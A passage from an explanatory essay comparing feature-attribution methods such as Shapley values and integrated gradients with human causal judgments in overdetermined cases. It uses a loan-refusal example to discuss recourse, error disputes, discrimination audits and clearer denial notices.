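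What counts as normal is less obvious in a loan application. High debt might be common among applicants, rare among those who get loans and contrary to the bank's policy. Someone who compares an applicant with other applicants could therefore favor a different explanation from someone who considers the bank's policy.

### Two causes as one

In all of these experiments, participants rated each cause separately. But someone explaining a refusal might say it happened "because of the debt and the short history", and philosophers disagree about whether only the pair is the cause when either factor alone would have been enough.

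Konuk and colleagues use the example of a stomachache that comes from eating at least two of three dishes: cheese, chocolate cake and blueberry pie. It seems more natural to blame the whole dessert plate than the cake or the pie alone. But if you eat cake at every meal and almost never eat pie, you may prefer to blame just the pie.

In two experiments, Konuk and colleagues found that people judge a combination such as "A and B" as a possible cause in its own right. Ratings of the combination depended on how likely its parts were, as ratings of single causes do. Participants did not simply combine their ratings of A and B. Counterfactual models predicted most of the results once the researchers extended them to cover combinations.

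Across the bank's 100 applicants, having both faults correlates perfectly with refusal under the AND rule, since the bank refuses exactly those people. Under the OR rule the correlation is only 0.33, below the 0.53 and 0.65 for the single faults, because the bank also refuses many people with just one. So by the correlation idea, the pair is the best explanation under the AND rule, while each fault is a better explanation than the pair under the OR rule. Halpern's 2015 definition does the opposite, making each fault a cause under the AND rule and only the pair a cause under the OR rule.

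The second experiment also produced some results that existing theories could not explain, especially when participants were explaining negative outcomes. Konuk and colleagues tentatively suggest that people sometimes imagine changing several causes as a single chunk, and a model based on this idea fits the unexpected results. If people thought about the bank this way, they would compare an applicant who has both faults with one who has neither. The pair of faults would then match the outcome perfectly under either rule, so "both" would be a natural explanation even where one fault was enough.

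## Where the methods and human judgment part, and when it matters

The table below compares scores from earlier sections with the billiard-ball ratings that Gerstenberg and colleagues collected. In the first three rows, each pair of scores is for high debt and a short history, and each pair of ratings is for balls A and B. The preemption row is the staged review that checks debt first. In the unused-copy row, the bank bases its decision on one debt column and ignores an identical one. In the last row, the bank uses the OR rule and has two debt columns, either of which is enough for refusal. The scores use a person with no faults as the reference, except for conditional Shapley values, which need a population and so appear as shares of the gap.

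| Case | But-for causes | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Degree of responsibility | People's ratings, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 76, 75 |
| Symmetric OR | neither | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 76, 76 |
| Preemption | neither | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 or 1, then 0 | 92, 4 |
| Unused copy | the column in use | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | marginal 1, 0; conditional 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | no human data |
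| One factor in two columns, plus a short history | none | 0 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | no human data |

A rating of 76 is not a share of anything, so only the patterns are comparable.

The methods differ most from human judgment on preemption, where four of them treat the two faults alike. The degree of responsibility matches human judgment, but only if someone supplies a model of the bank's steps.

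Under the OR rule, the but-for test and the plain gradient give neither fault any credit, while people held both balls largely responsible. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are closer to human judgment here because they give both faults some credit.

However, when the rule changes from AND to OR, the degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2, while people's ratings barely change. A method can therefore match human ratings closely without showing whether an applicant has to fix one fault or two.

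In the unused-copy row, the methods disagree. People who gave a backup ball almost no credit might also give none to a column that the bank ignored, but no one seems to have asked them. We also don't know whether people would count two debt columns as one cause.

### Direct comparisons with people

Three studies have compared attribution scores with the way people divide credit, all by teams that included SHAP's developers. The earliest is *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP. They told 52 people a story about three men who earned money according to the highest number of questions any of them got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right and earned $5, and participants divided the credit for the $5 among them.

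The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man gets $2 because he would have earned $4 alone, although the group would still have earned $5 without him. Lundberg and Lee found that the most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tried. This is some evidence that people credit a partly redundant contributor. But because the story is about money, participants may have thought about fair shares instead of causes.

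Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, asked 34 people to divide credit under an AND rule. They showed participants a small decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised someone's risk of a disease from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. Some people gave more credit to the fever, which the tree tested first, and fewer gave more to the cough.

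In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) asked 33 people to allocate blame for a "sickness score" among a fever, a cough and a headache. There were 12 cases, three for each of four rules: AND, OR, XOR (which gives extra points for exactly one of fever and cough) and a simple sum. In all 12, the most popular allocation matched the one given by the Shapley-based methods.

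This is weaker support for Shapley values than it seems. Only four of the cases included both a fever and a cough, and every rule treated those two symptoms alike, so any method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry would have divided the credit equally. The paper's description of its OR rule also gives the extra points only when exactly one of the two symptoms is present, which would make it the XOR rule, so it is unclear whether participants judged any case of overdetermination. The headache never affected the score, and the most popular allocation gave it nothing, but it was not a copy of another symptom.

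All three studies asked people to divide something, while the billiard-ball experiment collected a separate rating for each ball. No study seems to have collected both shares and separate causal ratings for the same redundant decision, so the different results may come from the questions rather than from how people think about the cases.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) used a more practical task, although it did not focus on redundant features. Participants judged for themselves how much each feature of an alert contributed. For most alerts, the model's prediction was correct and the correlation between SHAP's ranking and theirs was above 0.20, which the paper counts as strong agreement. But showing people SHAP values did not significantly change how well they did the task.

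### Reading a score that has been split

Splitting one factor's credit between two columns can mislead even experts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The data included two columns with the same information about education, so each looked less important than education was. The participants had a tutorial, the data and one of two explanation tools, and answered questions about how each column related to income. Only 3 identified the problem.

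The sample was small, but a loan applicant who sees only a list of percentages would be in a worse position. In a separate survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

An applicant receives an explanation of a single case, but a reader with enough explanations could detect the duplication. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human users with an algorithm whose task was to detect whether a dataset contained redundant features. With SHAP values for 1,000 cases, its accuracy was 74.7 percent when 10 percent of the data had the redundancy, and 99.7 percent when 90 percent did. With only the model's predictions, it did little better than chance.

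There seems to be no experiment on how people interpret two equal scores. Someone who reads "debt 50 percent, credit history 50 percent" might conclude that both faults were needed for the rejection, that either was enough, or that fixing one would get them halfway to a loan. Only the second conclusion is correct under the OR rule.

### Is disagreement with intuition a fault?

On one view, an attribution describes a mathematical function and doesn't have to match anyone's intuitions. A Shapley value is then correct if it is the right average of the model's responses, and a survey of people's judgments could not show it to be wrong. Janzing and colleagues' argument for marginal Shapley values fits this view.

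This view makes most sense for models that work in unexpected ways. If a model relies on something strange, an accurate explanation will look strange too, and people most need to see it then. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuitions. Choosing explanation methods for their agreement with intuition would make such mistakes harder to catch.

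The opposing view is that an attribution should answer a causal question well, because readers take it as an answer to one. Lundberg and Lee's tests assume that a good explanation of a model will agree with explanations from people who understand the model. Kumar and colleagues consider three reasons for wanting explanations: to respect the person affected, to help them get a different result, and to allow debate about whether the model's rules are justified. They argue that Shapley values are not naturally suited to any of these.

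They point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. For example, an applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it. But if the reference is the earlier group of 100 applicants under the OR rule, the Shapley values explain why the output was 1 instead of the average, 0.7, which no applicant could have received.

Bertossi and colleagues similarly observe that SHAP scores have no causal meaning attached to them, unlike scores based on responsibility.

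An attribution score can describe a function perfectly and still mislead someone who takes it as the reason for a refusal. But agreement with people isn't a reliable standard, because people disagree about how responsible overdetermining causes are, and when many things are involved they tend to assume that anything that took part was necessary.

An explanation's apparent helpfulness is also an unreliable standard. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value with no explanation, in 3,735 reviews by 37 analysts, some of them fraud professionals. None of the versions made the analysts' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident. Standard technical measures of explanation quality also poorly predicted how clear the analysts found an explanation.

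A better standard is whether the explanation correctly answers a question its reader has. The applicant with two faults might have at least three questions, and each requires a different test.

### Knowing what to change

The earlier applicant has a debt ratio of 80 percent and a 12-month history, and the bank's limits are 50 percent and 24 months. Under the OR rule, an applicant who is told only that each fault had a 50 percent share of the refusal might pay off the debt, reapply the next month and be refused again. The history can only grow with time, so the bank will not lend to this applicant for at least another year, even if the debt is paid off.

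The but-for scores are no better, because an applicant who sees two zeros may conclude that nothing would help. The degree of responsibility is more informative, since a highest score of 1/2 means that the applicant needs at least two repairs. But few applicants would know this, and when there are more faults, the scores do not show which repairs work together. In general, one score per feature cannot answer the question, so the applicant needs a list of the combinations of changes that would lead to approval.

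Kumar and colleagues describe two lines of research that come closer to this. *Counterfactual explanations* compare the applicant with someone who got the desired outcome, and *actionable recourse* considers only features that people can change. Neither problem is limited to redundant features. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a score equals 2 − (x − 1)², and the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and x gets all the credit for it. That person might try to raise x further, but that would lower the score.

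### Contesting an error

Suppose the 80 percent figure is wrong because the file includes a loan that the applicant has already repaid, and the true ratio is 40 percent. A 50 percent share for debt might suggest that correcting the error removes half of the case against the applicant. The but-for test correctly shows that correcting this entry alone would not change the decision, because the short history would still lead to a refusal.

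A bank should test all disputed entries together, though. If both the debt and the history were wrong, the bank could correct the debt alone and find that the refusal stood, then correct the history alone and find the same. It might dismiss both errors as harmless, even though the applicant would have got the loan if the file had been accurate.

Correcting a single error is still worthwhile because another lender might use an AND rule, and the error would be the applicant's only remaining fault once the history was long enough. In the US, applicants can dispute an error without showing that it changed the outcome. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, when a lender relies on a consumer report, its denial notice must mention the right to dispute the accuracy or completeness of "any information" in that report.

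Preemption can also hide a second reason for refusal. If the staged review stopped after the debt check, the bank could truthfully give debt as its only reason. An applicant who got the debt figure corrected might then be refused again for a fault that wasn't in the first notice.

### Auditing for a forbidden factor

In the original version of Urbaniak and colleagues' example, Alice's gender and her bad credit each get a Shapley value of 1/2 when the reference is a man with good credit. An auditor might conclude that gender was only half the reason for her rejection, even though her gender alone was enough to rule her out.

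Adding legitimate faults reduces gender's share further. If Alice had nine other faults, each enough for refusal, gender's share would be 1/10, but the bank's policy toward women would be the same. An auditor who flagged only features with large shares would miss discrimination against the applicants with the most other faults.

The but-for test also misses gender's role in Alice's case, but it works better across many applicants. If half of the women have good credit, changing gender alone would reverse the decision for that half. The auditor should also test sufficiency directly, by keeping gender fixed and varying everything else. At this bank, that test would show that no woman gets a loan, whatever else is in her file.

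The disagreement between Shapley values and human judgment matters most in preemption, where people's judgments are nearly unanimous and an even split misstates both the policy and what happened to Alice. But under the symmetric OR rule, an even split is a defensible way to divide credit, and the harm comes from reading it as advice.

### A clearer denial notice

US rules require a creditor to give reasons for a denial but not to explain how those reasons combine. Under the CFPB's commentary, a creditor that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason. If a factor triggers an automatic denial, the creditor must name it. The natural reading is that a bank should list both faults if it considered both and each was enough for refusal, but only the debt if it stopped after the debt check. The commentary does not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons, and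 creditors need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. These comments neither require a bank to mention that each reason was sufficient nor forbid it from doing so.

A more helpful notice under the OR rule could read:

> We refused your loan for two reasons. Your debt payments are 80 percent of your income, and our limit is 50 percent. Your credit history is 12 months long, and we require 24 months. Either reason was enough on its own, so you would need to meet both requirements to qualify. You can tell us if you think either figure is wrong, but correcting only one would not change this decision.

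From an explanation that lists each sufficient reason for the decision, the applicant can see what to change and whether an appeal could succeed. Two percentages don't show this. The list would also suit an auditor better, because it includes every reason that was sufficient.

A lender with a complicated model could write such a notice by changing the listed reasons to acceptable values, alone and in every combination, and rerunning the model each time. Four reasons have only 15 combinations. The lender would have to choose realistic values and keep related columns consistent, for example by changing both versions of the debt ratio together. If the applicant still failed after all four changes, the notice should mention that other obstacles remain.

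For the staged review, the notice should add that the bank did not check the applicant's credit history. It could also mention that the bank requires 24 months of history, so the applicant knows about the second check before reapplying.
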